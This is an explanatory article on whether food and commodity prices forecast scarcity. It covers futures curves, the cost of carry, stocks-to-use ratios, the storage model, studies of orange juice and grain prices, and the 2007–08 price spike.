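# Can market prices of food and commodities be read as forecasts of future scarcity?

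## What are commodity prices, futures curves and stocks?

A commodity is a basic good, such as wheat, copper or crude oil, that buyers treat as interchangeable. A tonne of wheat of a given grade sells for much the same price whichever farm grew it. Many commodities can also be stored. Grain lasts for a year or more in a silo, and copper can stay in a warehouse indefinitely. A person who expects a good to become hard to get can buy it now and hold it, which raises today's price. For this reason, economists have argued that today's prices already contain a forecast of later scarcity. Testing that argument requires some trading terms and a clear definition of "scarcity", which people use to mean several different things.

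### Spot prices and futures prices

The spot price, or cash price, is the price for delivery now. A futures price is the price that a buyer and a seller agree today for delivery at a stated later date. Their futures contract sets the price and quantity, and it trades on an exchange. Most traders close their contracts before the delivery date by making the opposite trade, according to *Futures Market Basics* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States. As a result, little wheat is delivered under wheat contracts.

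American farmers, grain merchants and food processors have used futures since the late 1800s (CFTC, 2020), mostly to protect themselves against price changes, which is called hedging. For example, a farmer who will harvest wheat in three months can sell a futures contract today at $6.24 a bushel. If the spot price at harvest is $5.50, the contract price will also be $5.50, because the contract is then for immediate delivery. The farmer sells the wheat to a local merchant for $5.50 and buys back the contract at $5.50, making 74 cents on the contract and $6.24 in total. If the spot price is $7.00 instead, the farmer sells the wheat for $7.00 but loses 76 cents on the contract, and again ends up with $6.24. A miller who must buy wheat in three months can fix its cost by making the opposite trade.

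Farmers and millers do not always want to trade the same quantity on the same day, so a speculator often takes the other side. Speculation means buying or selling to profit from an expected price change, with or without holding the good. Someone who expects a worse shortage than others do, and so thinks wheat will cost $7.00 at harvest, can buy futures at $6.24 today without ever owning any wheat. The CFTC warns that many individuals lose everything they put in and can owe more.

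Hedging makes it harder to read a futures price as a prediction. The farmer might expect wheat to sell for $6.30 at harvest and still sell at $6.24, because a certain $6.24 is worth more to a family with a bank loan than an uncertain $6.30. The 6-cent difference is a risk premium, the gap between a futures price and the expected spot price that compensates whoever takes on the risk. The premium can't be observed directly because it depends on what people expect.

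### Reading a futures curve

A futures curve shows today's futures prices arranged by delivery date. Both tables use invented wheat prices, in dollars per bushel. In the first table, wheat for later delivery costs more than wheat for delivery now, a pattern called contango.

| Contango: delivery | Price agreed today |
|---|---|
| Now (spot) | 6.00 |
| In 3 months | 6.24 |
| In 6 months | 6.48 |
| In 9 months | 6.72 |

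The upward slope, called contango, may reflect only the cost of holding grain, not an expected shortage. Someone who holds a bushel until later pays for storage and insurance, say 5 cents a month, and gives up the interest on $6.00, which at 6 percent a year is another 3 cents a month. Together these expenses, called the cost of carry, come to 24 cents a quarter, exactly the step between one price and the next. In *What is Contango and Backwardation*, CME Group, which runs the big American commodity exchanges, lists storage, financing and insurance as the ordinary reasons for contango.

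The second table shows backwardation, in which later delivery costs less than delivery now.

| Backwardation: delivery | Price agreed today |
|---|---|
| Now (spot) | 8.00 |
| In 3 months | 7.50 |
| In 6 months | 7.10 |
| In 9 months | 6.80 |

Buyers here pay $8.00 for wheat now, although they could agree today to pay $7.10 for wheat delivered in six months. They do so because a mill without wheat stands idle. The benefit of having the physical good at hand, which a futures contract does not give, is called the convenience yield. Traders state the slope of the futures curve as a price difference. In an example from the CFTC's *Futures Glossary*, gold costs $360 an ounce for January delivery and $355 for June, a backwardation of $5.

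The oil futures curve went into steep backwardation in 2026 after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. In *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026) describe the result as the largest oil supply shock in history. Futures prices rose much less than many people had expected, which led to a debate over whether traders were too calm about a long disruption. Haag and colleagues, who work at the US Federal Reserve, caution that a futures price is what buyers and sellers agree on today, often to reduce their risk, and need not be anyone's forecast of where the price will end up. As is common, they use the price of the futures contract about to expire as the spot price, so the "spot price" in such a study may itself come from the futures market.

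### Four meanings of scarcity

Scarcity, in the broadest sense, is how hard a good is to get relative to what people want. After the strait closed, oil was scarce for refiners, who could not get enough of it, even though the quantity underground had hardly changed. We need separate names for four meanings of scarcity.

Physical depletion, the running down of what the earth contains, is hard to measure. The usual measure is reserves, the quantity in known deposits that companies can mine at a profit with present technology and prices. *Imperfect Measures*, a chapter on mineral depletion by the economist John Tilton, compares reserves to working inventories. Companies add to them by exploring and improving their methods, and in many industries they have little reason to add more once they hold 20 to 30 years of production. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore does not show when a metal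 will run out. Tilton also doubts that anyone will ever extract the last drop of oil, because rising costs would eliminate demand for it long before then.

A present shortage exists when buyers want more of a good now than sellers can deliver at the usual price. A closed strait, a strike or a failed harvest can cause a shortage within weeks, and one caused by a strike can end when the strike does.

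An expected shortage is one that people foresee but have not yet felt. At the start of December 2026, maize was plentiful and cheap on world markets. Around the same time, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported that South African farmers might plant about 10 percent less maize for 2027 because of expensive inputs and the weather risks of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. To be a forecast, a price would have to reflect this kind of scarcity before it occurred.

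A family can also go hungry while shops are full, because its wages have fallen or its work has gone. What people can afford depends on incomes as much as on prices. *Taking affordability seriously*, from the American think tank the Economic Policy Institute, points out that a new car cost $600 in the 1930s, which does not mean Americans were richer then. A market price reflects only what people are able to spend, so when a whole district loses its income, the price of grain there may stay the same or even fall as hunger spreads.

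Whether prices forecast scarcity depends on which of these meanings is used. A price that responds within an hour to a blocked port may contain no information about how much copper will be left in the ground in 2080, or about who will be able to buy bread next spring.

### Real prices

Almost every dollar price is higher than it was a generation ago, so comparisons over time need real prices, which are adjusted for general inflation or measured against wages. Economists calculate a real price by dividing the dollar price by an index called a deflator. The choice of deflator can change whether the real price appears to have risen or fallen.

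Between January 2000 and December 2025, US consumer prices rose 92.6 percent and average hourly wages rose 131.1 percent, according to Human Progress, which uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data. A bag of flour whose price doubled from $2.00 to $4.00 over that period would have become about 4 percent more expensive relative to consumer prices (2 / 1.926 = 1.04) but about 13 percent cheaper relative to wages (2 / 2.311 = 0.87). A worker who earned $14.00 an hour in 2000, and whose pay rose at the average rate, would have needed 8.6 minutes to earn the first bag and 7.4 minutes to earn the second. The same is true of any good whose money price rose by more than 92.6 percent and less than 131.1 percent: it became more expensive relative to consumer prices and cheaper relative to wages.

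Both calculations are correct. The consumer price index shows how much of other goods a buyer gives up for the flour, and the wage shows how much working time. *Getting Real*, a paper on deflating prices, says that the right index depends on what one is studying, and that economists mostly use the consumer price index because it reflects the inflation that households face. *Trends in Real Prices of Representative Mineral Commodities, 1890-1957* explains a drawback of using wages: the economic significance of an hour's work changes as an economy becomes more efficient. A mineral can take fewer hours of work to buy because labour has become more productive everywhere, even if nothing has changed at the mine. The study therefore ran its calculations in both wages and constant dollars.

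Even with one kind of deflator, adjusting the index can affect the measured trend in real prices. Svedberg and Tilton found a significant downward trend in the long record of copper prices when they deflated them with a standard, unadjusted index. They cite research showing that such indices overestimate inflation, which makes later real prices look lower than they were.

### Why a price rise does not show its cause

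When a metal's real price rises, the metal has become harder to get, but the price alone does not identify the reason. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asks the reader to imagine either that someone has found a new use for tin or that one of the sources of tin has disappeared. In both cases the price rises and people who use tin respond by using less. They need to know only that other buyers can now put part of their usual tin to better use. The few who know about the new use send tin towards it, and others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from further sources. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those, and to everything made of tin, though hardly anyone who takes part knows what started it.

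Hayek thought the great merit of prices was that they give each person the small amount of information needed to act sensibly. The underlying knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and no central office could collect it.

A tin user can respond to a higher price without knowing why it rose, but a forecaster needs to know the cause. If a mine flooded, the price may fall once the mine is drained. If a new industry began buying tin, the price may stay high until another mine opens. Quantities help to distinguish the two cases, because buyers as a whole end up with less tin when supply has shrunk and usually with more when demand has grown. But figures on production and use arrive late.

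In real months, unlike in the tin example, several causes affect prices at once. The FAO's index of world food prices fell by 1.3 percent in November 2026. Maize prices dropped sharply as the American harvest came in, while rice rose by 4.8 percent on renewed buying by Asian importers. Sugar fell by 9.7 percent, and the largest reason was that Brazil's currency had lost value against the dollar. World prices are in dollars and Brazilian growers pay their costs in reais, so they could accept fewer dollars for the same sugar. The fall in sugar prices was therefore not a reliable sign that sugar would become more plentiful.

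Sellers with enough power can also raise a price by themselves. Tilton attributes the jump in oil prices in the early 1970s more to the business cycle and the market power of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, than to any growing difficulty in finding oil.

### Stocks and the stocks-to-use ratio

Because the price alone leaves many questions unanswered, analysts also look at stocks, the quantities of a good that farmers, merchants, processors and governments hold. Most fields yield one grain harvest a year and people eat every day, so stocks are large just after the harvest and shrink until the next. What remains at the end of the season is the reserve against a bad year, and if nothing remains, the market is in a stock-out. Hoarding means holding more of the physical good than usual because the holder expects a shortage or a higher price.

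The stocks-to-use ratio divides the stocks at the end of a season by a year's consumption, because the same quantity lasts less time when consumption is higher. Zulauf (2026) illustrates this with American corn in *Burdensome Grain & Oilseed Stocks?*. Stocks at the end of the 2025 crop year were an estimated 2.1 billion bushels. In 1974, when annual use was 4.6 billion bushels, that quantity would have lasted nearly half a year. Annual use has since grown to 16.5 billion bushels, so the same quantity is now 13 percent of a year's use, or less than seven weeks' supply.

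Definitions of the stocks-to-use ratio vary slightly. *Stocks-to-use ratio*, from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, divides a country's stocks by its domestic consumption alone. Zulauf also counts exports as use, which gives a lower ratio for an exporter such as the United States. Both definitions give the same ratio for the world as a whole, because one country's exports are another's supplies.

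In November 2026 the FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast a world stocks-to-use ratio for cereals of 32.4 percent at the close of the 2026/27 seasons, almost four months of consumption. This overstates what an importing country could buy in an emergency. Much of the forecast increase in stocks is wheat accumulating in Russia and Ukraine because of disrupted exports. China also holds about 49 percent of the world's grain and oilseed stocks, according to the US figures that Zulauf uses, though outsiders are unsure of the true amount. China's ratio is about 55 percent, against 17 percent for all other countries together. Zulauf expects China always to keep large stocks, partly because of an old fear of unrest over food.

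The USDA Economic Research Service's *2011 ratio of stocks-to-use for total world grains and oilseeds* (2011) gives the general rule as "the lower the ratio, the tighter the market". The rule holds only loosely. Zulauf calculates that, over half a century, the world ratio in one year explains 34 percent of the variation in what American growers of nine field crops earn, after costs, in the next year, while the American corn ratio explains only 10 percent. World stocks were already low for several years before the farm boom of 2007 to 2013, but growers' returns stayed poor. Low stocks usually have to be combined with a bad harvest or a change of policy before returns rise.

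The puzzle was reversed in the spring of 2026, when stocks were about normal but prices were low. Zulauf tentatively suggests that buyers and sellers were counting on good weather. World yields had been at or above trend since 2012, and traders may have come to see a poor year as less likely than usual. If so, a shortfall in any one major growing region would probably push prices up, even with normal stocks.

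## Why would today's price contain a forecast?

Zulauf suggested that buyers in the spring of 2026 were counting on good weather. This assumes that expectations about the next harvest affect what people pay for grain today. They matter today because grain bought now can be stored and sold next winter.

The economist Julian Simon made the boldest case that prices forecast scarcity in *The Ultimate Resource II*. If people have reason to think that a material will cost much more to obtain in the future, speculators will hoard it to sell at the higher price, and their buying raises the price now. Simon concluded that the current price is the best measure of both current and future scarcity, by which he did not mean physical depletion. In the book's first chapter, *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, he argues that if copper or oil were much scarcer than it is, we would see a price that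 had kept rising rather than empty shelves, because firms would have begun stockpiling for resale long before.

Simon challenged anyone who expected minerals to become scarcer to buy them and make money at his expense. The buyer would not have to wait ten or twenty years for the shortage, because the price would rise as soon as other traders also expected it. In 1980, Simon bet on metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich.

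Simon also granted exceptions. When a government holds a price down, scarcity shows up as queues and rationing instead. Like Tilton, he thought that OPEC's market power had raised the oil price in the early 1970s, and he accepted that food gets harder to buy when incomes fall. Grain can also become more expensive when people get richer and eat more meat, because farmers then feed more grain to animals. Simon thought this need not be a problem, but it is for people whose own incomes have not risen.

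A merchant who stores oil cares about next year's price, whatever its cause, and would store as eagerly on news of a cartel as on news that wells were failing. Today's price is therefore at best a forecast of a later price, and working out how much oil or grain there will be at that later date takes a further inference.

### The storage condition

Merchants who buy wheat to sell next year have to recover the cost of carry, so as a group they keep buying until

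expected price next year = (price now + storage cost) × (1 + interest rate).

If the left side is larger, storing grain is profitable, so more merchants buy it. This raises today's price and lowers the price they expect next year, because more grain will be on sale then. If the right side is larger, merchants sell their stored grain until the two sides match or the grain runs out.

Suppose the price of a tonne of wheat is $600 minus $4 for every million tonnes that people consume. A harvest of 100 million tonnes then sells for $200 a tonne. Storing a tonne until next year costs $10, and interest is 5 percent. If everyone expects another harvest of the same size, nobody stores wheat, because a tonne bought at $200 would cost the merchant $220.50 by next year and sell for $200.

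Then news comes that the next harvest will be only 80 million tonnes. Without storage, next year's price would be $280, so a merchant who buys at $200 expects to make $59.50 a tonne. Merchants start buying. Once they have stored 5 million tonnes, consumers have 95 million left, today's price is $220, and next year's expected price is $260. The expected profit has fallen to $18.50 a tonne. If merchants stored 10 million tonnes, both prices would be $240 and they would lose money.

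If S million tonnes are stored, the price is 200 + 4S now and is expected to be 280 − 4S next year. The profit from storing more disappears when 280 − 4S = (210 + 4S) × 1.05, which gives S ≈ 7.3. Today's price rises from $200 to about $229, and next year's expected price falls from $280 to about $251. People eat 92.7 million tonnes this year and 87.3 million next year, instead of 100 million and 80 million.

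The same calculation for other harvests gives this table.

| Expected harvest next year (million tonnes) | Stored now (million tonnes) | Price now | Expected price next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $200.00 | $200.00 |
| 95 | 0 | $200.00 | $220.00 |
| 90 | 2.4 | $209.50 | $230.50 |
| 80 | 7.3 | $229.00 | $251.00 |
| 70 | 12.1 | $248.50 | $271.50 |

In the last three rows, the news gets worse and today's price rises by almost $40. The gap between the two prices grows only from $21 to $23, because it is just the cost of carry. The slope of the futures curve would therefore be nearly the same whether traders expected a harvest of 90 or of 70. The news shows up in today's price, which rises above $200. A mild expected shortage can leave today's price unchanged, as in the row for 95, because the expected gain does not cover the cost of carry.

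The expected price is an average of the possible prices. If traders think harvests of 70 and 90 million tonnes are equally likely, they store the same 7.3 million tonnes and today's price is again $229. Next year's price will be either $291 or $211, so the forecast of $251 will miss by $40 even though no trader made a mistake.

Speculators who expect a worse harvest can also change the forecast by buying futures. In this simple market, with no risk premium, futures cost $251. If speculators push the price up to $260, a merchant can buy wheat at $229, spend $22 on storage and interest, and lock in a $9 profit by selling a futures contract. Merchants therefore store more wheat, which raises the spot price too.

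### Orange juice and frost

If the argument is right, prices should move when the news arrives, before the good runs short. To test this, researchers need news that they can date and that prices did not cause. *Orange Juice and Weather* (Roll, 1984) uses a suitable case, frozen concentrated orange juice. More than 98 percent of American production came from the area around Orlando, Florida, so supply depended heavily on the weather in one place, and the price of juice does not affect the weather.

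Roll found a statistically significant relation between daily changes in orange juice futures prices and the errors that followed in official temperature forecasts. Vaughan Williams, in *Can orange juice help forecast the weather?*, explains that if juice futures close higher than they opened, a forecaster could infer that the official forecast is probably a little too warm. Roll told a newspaper that the traders "have their own meteorologists" and a bigger incentive to be right than the weather service has.

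However, temperature surprises explained only 1 to 4 percent of the variation in price changes, and other economists cited Roll's paper as evidence that prices move mostly for no good reason. Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003) disagreed in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?* They argued that averaging over all days hides the effect of freezes, because an unexpected fall from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't harm oranges, while a fall from 30 to 25 ruins the crop.

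A study compared orange juice futures prices with Orlando temperatures from 1967 to 1998. In winter, up to the first freeze, the temperature fell to 35°F or below on only 5 percent of days, but those days accounted for 69 percent of the variation in price changes. Near freezing, temperature explained about half of the variation. Prices also reacted to official crop estimates. More than 40 percent of the variation in the autumn occurred on the day in October when the US Department of Agriculture published its first forecast of the orange harvest.

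Their figures also suggest that traders allowed for the risk of a freeze in advance. Juice futures rose by an average of 12.7 percent over the 11 winters with a damaging freeze and fell by an average of 6.1 percent over the 19 without one. We would expect that fall if the December price already included some chance of a freeze. The average change over all 30 winters was a gain of about 0.8 percent, close to what a fair forecast would give, though 30 winters are too few to be sure.

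Such forecasts can prove wrong within a day. In January 1986, orange juice futures rose by the exchange's daily limit of 5 cents after a freeze warning, then lost almost all of that gain the next day when the damage turned out to be small (Associated Press, *Orange Juice Futures Drop*, 1986). On ordinary days, price changes are hard to interpret. Baur and Orazem (1994) found that announcements about the orange crop moved prices significantly, but that changes in supply could not explain most price variation.

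### Grain before the harvest

Juice futures are contracts for later delivery, so they could respond to a freeze even if nobody stored any juice. *Weather shocks, traders' expectations, and food prices* (Letta, Montalbano and Pierre, 2021) looked instead at what traders in India paid for grain already harvested. It matched monthly wholesale prices of maize, rice and wheat in Indian districts from 2004 to 2017 with a drought index, which compares the local balance of rainfall and evaporation with what is normal for the time of year. It used only the months between sowing and harvest, when the crop is still in the field and a drought cannot yet have reduced the amount of grain on sale.

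Prices rose anyway, by 2.1 percent for each unit of drier-than-normal weather on the index. In the last month before the harvest, when traders could be more certain of the damage, the rise was about 3.8 percent. Slightly wet weather lowered prices and very heavy rain raised them, which fits the fact that a little extra rain helps crops and too much harms them.

Letta and colleagues compared the last growing month with the first month of the harvest to see how much of the price rise came early. Drought had raised prices by about 4.4 percent before the harvest, and the arrival of the poor crop added only about 0.8 percentage points, so about 85 percent of the rise came in advance.

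A drought might also raise prices by damaging roads or stored grain. Letta and colleagues checked the months after the harvest, when no crop was growing, and found no effect of the weather on prices. They could not rule out changes in local demand. They also had no direct record of how much grain traders held, so they could show that prices rose early but not the storage that is supposed to cause the rise. India's grain markets are also largely closed to imports, and a local drought would probably affect prices less in a port that buys from the whole world.

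*The Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Supply News* (Känzig, 2021) includes oil inventories in its analysis. Känzig used OPEC's announcements of how much oil its members plan to produce. In December 2006, for example, OPEC said it would cut production by 500,000 barrels a day from the following February, and the oil price immediately rose by about 2 percent. Känzig measured the change in futures prices on the day of each of 119 announcements between 1983 and 2017, and used a statistical model to trace what followed.

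After news that raised the oil price by 10 percent, world production hardly changed at first, then gradually fell by at most 0.7 percent. Stocks rose by as much as 1.2 percent. An unexpected cut in current production lowers stocks instead, because people draw on them to fill the gap. A rising price is therefore a sign of an expected shortage if stocks are also rising, and of a present one if they are falling.

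The exact percentages are less certain. Inventories stayed high for longer than the theory predicts, and governments hold a significant share of them for reasons other than profit. Mori and Peersman also object in *Estimating the Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Supply News* that earlier movements in financial markets help predict the supposed surprises, so the price changes on announcement days contain more than news about oil.

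Expecting a large harvest can also lower today's price, because people who hold grain can sell it sooner. farmdoc daily (2025), a University of Illinois publication on farm economics, uses this to explain why American corn stayed cheap in the 2024/25 season even though stocks were historically low: buyers expected the next crop to be large. In July 2025 the official estimate for that crop was 181 bushels an acre. A yield of 187 would have been consistent with a price below $4 a bushel, and farmdoc daily inferred from the actual price that traders expected a yield between 181 and 187.

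The article warned that traders might also have had a different view of how much corn people would use. In the same month, Reuters' *Corn futures slip further as US crop conditions improve* (2025) attributed the fall in prices to good weather and described worries that tariff disputes would reduce demand, which would also lower prices.

Gouel and Legrand (2025), in *The role of storage in commodity markets*, tested the whole theory on world prices and quantities of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat combined. Their storage model reproduced most of the patterns in the data, including the tendency of high prices to persist from one year to the next. In the 2022 version, they attributed 42 percent of this persistence to carried-over stocks. But real prices moved much less closely with production and consumption than prices in the model did. Inferring the size of a harvest from a price is therefore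 much less reliable in practice than in the wheat example.

### What the argument needs

The argument needs somebody to hold stocks, and holders can act only on what they believe. Simon's own chapter describes how Japanese officials and companies feared shortages of every raw material after the 1973 oil embargo and bought huge quantities of copper, iron ore, pulp, sulphur and coking coal. They soon had warehouses full of expensive materials and were trying to get out of their contracts. Buying out of mistaken fear raises today's price just as much as buying on good information.

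Prices must also be free to rise. In the wheat example, suppose the government announces that it will not let wheat sell for more than $210 next year. Buying and storing a tonne costs $220.50, so nobody stores, and today's price stays at $200 as if no bad harvest were coming.

Merchants also need affordable credit. If they had to pay 30 percent interest instead of 5, they would store less than 1 million tonnes, and the same news would raise today's price by only $3. Letta and colleagues studied traders partly for this reason. Traders in India often own stores and can usually borrow, while many farmers have to sell at harvest because they need the money.

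Finally, the shortage must come soon enough for it to be worth storing the commodity until then. Boudoukh and colleagues note that orange juice is expensive to store and that only a fraction of it lasts from one year to the next, so they expect long-run changes in supply or demand to have little effect on its price. Wheat keeps better, but a merchant who buys at $200 must sell at about $458 after ten years to cover storage and interest. Simon's answer was that the merchant can sell as soon as others accept the news, but the next buyer has to pay for storage and interest too. Traders could therefore expect the price of wheat to rise steadily and double within ten years, and still have no reason to store any today.

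## What happens to the forecast when stocks run out?

The merchants in the wheat example sometimes chose not to store grain, but after a bad harvest they may have none to store. They cannot use next year's grain to cover the shortage, because it has not grown yet. Wright (2009), in *International grain reserves and other instruments to address volatility in grain markets*, says that a market with no stocks cannot "borrow from the future". Wright, an agricultural economist at Berkeley, traces much of the strange behaviour of grain prices to this restriction.

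### A bad harvest before a good one

Suppose the bad harvest comes first. Farmers bring in 80 million tonnes this year, no wheat is left in storage, and everyone expects a normal 100 million tonnes next year. With the same demand as before, wheat costs $280 a tonne now and people expect it to cost $200 next year. The $80 gap remains because consumers can't eat next year's crop early. If they could eat 10 million tonnes of it this year, each year would have 90 million tonnes and the price would be $240 in both.

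A merchant who buys wheat at $280 and pays for storage and interest needs to sell it for $304.50 next year to break even. Wheat will cost that much only if next year's harvest is below about 74 million tonnes. Until people expect a harvest that bad, nobody stores wheat and today's price does not move.

| Expected harvest next year (million tonnes) | Stored now (million tonnes) | Price now | Expected price next year |
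|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | $280.00 | $120.00 |
| 100 | 0 | $280.00 | $200.00 |
| 80 | 0 | $280.00 | $280.00 |
| 70 | 1.9 | $287.50 | $312.50 |
| 60 | 6.8 | $307.00 | $333.00 |

If people had expected a harvest of 120 million tonnes and then learned that it would be 80 million, the price they expect next year would more than double, but today's price would still be $280. That price reflects the present shortage and contains almost no information about an expected shortage.

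When stocks have run out, a speculator who expects a worse harvest may push next year's futures price from $200 to $220, but this no longer affects the spot price, because no merchant will buy wheat at $280 to deliver it at $220. Some evidence from metals fits this. *Forecasting Commodity Prices* (2021), a review, reports an argument by Tilton and others that rising futures prices should raise spot prices in strong contango (when futures prices are well above spot prices) but not in backwardation (when they are below). Gulley and Tilton found support for this argument in copper prices, and Fernandez found that the spot and futures prices of six industrial metals moved together more closely in contango.

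Stocks can effectively run out while there is still grain in the silos, because the trade cannot run without some grain on trains, in ports and in the bins of mills. Wright puts this working minimum at close to 20 percent of a year's use, but warns that the figures are notoriously imprecise. When stocks fall near the minimum, prices can rise very sharply. In 1972/73, when there were almost no stocks above the minimum, world wheat production fell by less than 2 percent and the annual price more than doubled. People who live on wheat, rice or maize will cut other spending, even on health and schooling, before they eat less grain, so it takes a large price rise to reduce consumption by a little.

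### The competitive storage model

The examples so far covered only two years, and everyone knew what harvest to expect. Real merchants face uncertain harvests in every future year. What they will pay for grain now depends on the price they expect for next year, which depends on how much other merchants will store then, which depends on the price expected for the year after that. Economists analyze this with the competitive storage model.

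The model has many merchants, none of them big enough to affect the price. They care about their average profit and don't mind risk. They know how likely each size of harvest is and how consumers respond to prices. In the simplest version each harvest is a random draw, farmers do not plant more when prices are high, and the storage cost per tonne and the interest rate never change. Two conditions then determine how much merchants store:

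- If they store anything, the price now plus the storage cost equals the expected price next year divided by (1 + interest rate).
- If they store nothing, the price now plus the storage cost is at least as high as that.

The first condition is the storage condition from the wheat example. The second allows today's price to be far above the price people expect.

Wright credits Gustafson with the first satisfactory solution, in 1958. A computer can find it by starting with a guess at next year's price for every possible supply of grain, working out how much merchants would store this year if the guess were right, and using the resulting prices as the next guess. It repeats this until the prices stop changing. In the solution, merchants hold stocks when the price is below a threshold, and they expect it to rise by the cost of carry. When the price is above the threshold, they hold none and expect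 it to fall or to rise by less than the cost of carry.

The wheat example shows why this produces long quiet periods and rare spikes. Suppose people have 120 million tonnes this year and expect a harvest of 100 million next year. Merchants store 7.7 million tonnes and the price is $151. If 10 million tonnes are lost this year, merchants store 5.1 million tonnes less, consumers eat 4.9 million less, and the price rises by about $20. But if there are only 100 million tonnes this year, merchants store nothing. Losing 10 million tonnes then raises the price by $40, because consumers absorb the whole loss.

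Merchants can always buy more grain when it is cheap, which limits how far the price falls, but once they have sold all their stocks they can't limit how far it rises. Wright's charts of American wheat and maize prices since 1950 show this pattern. Prices usually moved within a moderate range, with a few steep rises followed by even steeper falls, and no troughs as prominent as the peaks. Storage also makes one year's price resemble the next year's, since grain left over from a good harvest keeps the price down for another year.

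Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, applied the competitive storage model to thirteen commodities and found that it could explain rare, violent price spikes but was less successful with years when prices were calm. In *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics* (1996), they concluded that storage did not explain why prices are so similar from one year to the next.

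Cafiero, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2011), in *The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model*, thought part of the problem was imprecise calculation. A computer calculates the model's prices at a limited number of points and interpolates between them. With far more points, they obtained quite different estimates for most commodities. Their results supported the model for coffee, copper, jute, maize, palm oil, sugar and tin, and the estimated model matched the observed persistence of prices. Stock-outs were infrequent for all of these except sugar.

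The dispute isn't over. Legrand (2023) reproduced the main results of the 2011 paper, but a record of the replication lists challenges to their robustness. Gouel and Legrand (2021) object that all these tests used only prices, which requires restrictive assumptions. In such tests, a stock-out is a year when the price was above the estimated threshold, whether or not stores were actually empty. When Gouel and Legrand later included quantities, they attributed less than half of the persistence in grain prices to storage. The evidence for the model is therefore better for price spikes than for ordinary years.

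### Convenience yield and backwardation

In the strict model, merchants hold no grain when they expect its price to fall by next year, but real merchants do hold some. The American economist Holbrook Working found that wheat firms kept stocks even when futures prices were below the spot price, so they were certain to lose money on storage alone. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor called the benefit that made up for this loss a convenience yield.

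For any delivery date,

futures price = spot price + interest + storage cost − convenience yield.

In the backwardation table at the start, wheat cost $8.00 a bushel now and $7.50 for delivery in three months. Storage and insurance at 5 cents a month come to 15 cents, and interest at 6 percent a year adds 12 cents. A mill that buys now and holds the wheat for three months pays 77 cents a bushel more than one that buys a futures contract, so having the wheat at hand must be worth about 77 cents. In the contango table the same calculation gives zero. The calculation uses only today's prices, so it works even if the futures price contains a risk premium.

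The convenience yield depends on how much grain is in stock. The first few truckloads in a mill's bins keep it from closing, while the hundredth sits unused. Brennan developed this idea in 1958, arguing that firms gain less from holding a little more of a good when they already hold a lot of it. When stocks are large, the convenience yield is close to zero, and futures prices exceed the spot price by roughly the full cost of carry. When stocks are low, the convenience yield can exceed the cost of carry, and the futures curve then slopes downwards.

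According to *Forecasting Commodity Prices*, Symeonidis and colleagues studied 21 commodities and found that backwardation was more likely and prices were more volatile when inventories were low. Geman and Ohana also found a link between inventories and price volatility in oil and natural gas.

Wright offers another reason why merchants hold some stocks at a loss. Some grain is in places that are hard to reach, and its owners will move it only for a very high price. A national total can therefore include grain that is not currently available to a mill that needs it. Under either explanation, steep backwardation is a sign of a present shortage, and the high spot price is not a forecast that wheat will be scarce next year.

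### The price spike of 2007–08

Knowing the size of stocks helps a forecaster even when the price looks normal. In the wheat example, the price after an average harvest is $200 a tonne. If there are no stocks, losing another 10 million tonnes would raise the price by $40, about twice as much as when stocks are ample.

Something similar happened before 2008. Wright describes how people in China, India and elsewhere ate more meat as they became richer, which used more grain as animal feed, while American and European policies diverted maize and oilseeds into fuel. Stocks shrank, yet in 2005 the FAO's food price index was less than 20 percent above its 1998–2000 average. It rose faster from 2006, and by the summer of 2008 it was more than twice its 2005 level. The price of one type of American wheat tripled between the spring of 2007 and the next winter, then lost most of that gain within a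 year. The price of rice rose the most, after several exporting countries restricted their sales. The panic ended when it became clear that the 2008 harvest was good, and by the end of the year the index was back to its early 2007 level.

Wright argues that growing incomes and planned biofuel production could not have caused a sudden jump in prices, since everyone could see them coming. They had already raised prices gradually, as the storage argument would predict. They also used up stocks, so later surprises had a larger effect. Two such surprises were a drought in Australia that lasted longer than any seen before and a jump in the oil price that made it profitable to turn even more maize into ethanol.

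Several well-known studies attributed a percentage of the spike to each cause. Wright objects that this makes sense only if the effects are additive, and they aren't. In the wheat example, three successive losses of 10 million tonnes might cut the supply from 120 to 90 million and raise the price by about $20, $30 and $40 in turn. A drought that caused one of these losses would account for less than a quarter of the total price rise if it came first and almost half if it came last, although it destroyed the same amount of wheat.

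Bobenrieth, Wright and Zeng (2013), in *Stocks-to-use ratios and prices as indicators of vulnerability to spikes*, looked for a ratio that could have given a warning. They used real prices with the long-run trend removed, and converted wheat, maize and rice into calories, because people and animals can replace one grain with another. Between 1961 and 2007, the price of calories and the calorie stocks-to-use ratio outside China had a correlation of −0.58. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the price always fell in exact step as the ratio rose, and 0 would mean no such relation.)

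Each grain's price was also more closely related to the calorie ratio than to that grain's own ratio. For rice, the correlation was −0.47 with the calorie ratio and −0.17 with the rice ratio. Low stocks of wheat and maize apparently matter to rice buyers too, as the events of 2007 and 2008 suggest. The estimates imply five stock-outs for wheat and six each for maize and rice, but only two for calories as a whole.

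They also calculated how often prices and stocks moved between fifths of their range from one year to the next. When the price of calories was in its lowest fifth, it rose to its highest fifth the next year about one time in nine. The stocks-to-use ratio never fell from its top two fifths to its lowest fifth in one year. Low prices therefore offered less protection against a spike than large stocks did. These frequencies are rough because each comes from about ten years at most.

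Low stocks showed how strongly prices would respond to a surprise, but not when a spike would come. Zulauf's figures on farmers' returns also suggest this.

### How much grain is there?

Bobenrieth and colleagues call the stocks data "no doubt unreliable". Many governments don't count what is in their country's silos, and some keep the figures secret. Statisticians then estimate stocks by subtracting use from supply, so any error in the harvest estimate carries over into the stocks estimate and can build up over the years. Nobody directly measures how much people eat, either. Wright points out that grain statistics refer to "disappearance" instead of consumption, because a sack of rice in a family's kitchen has left the market but hasn't been eaten.

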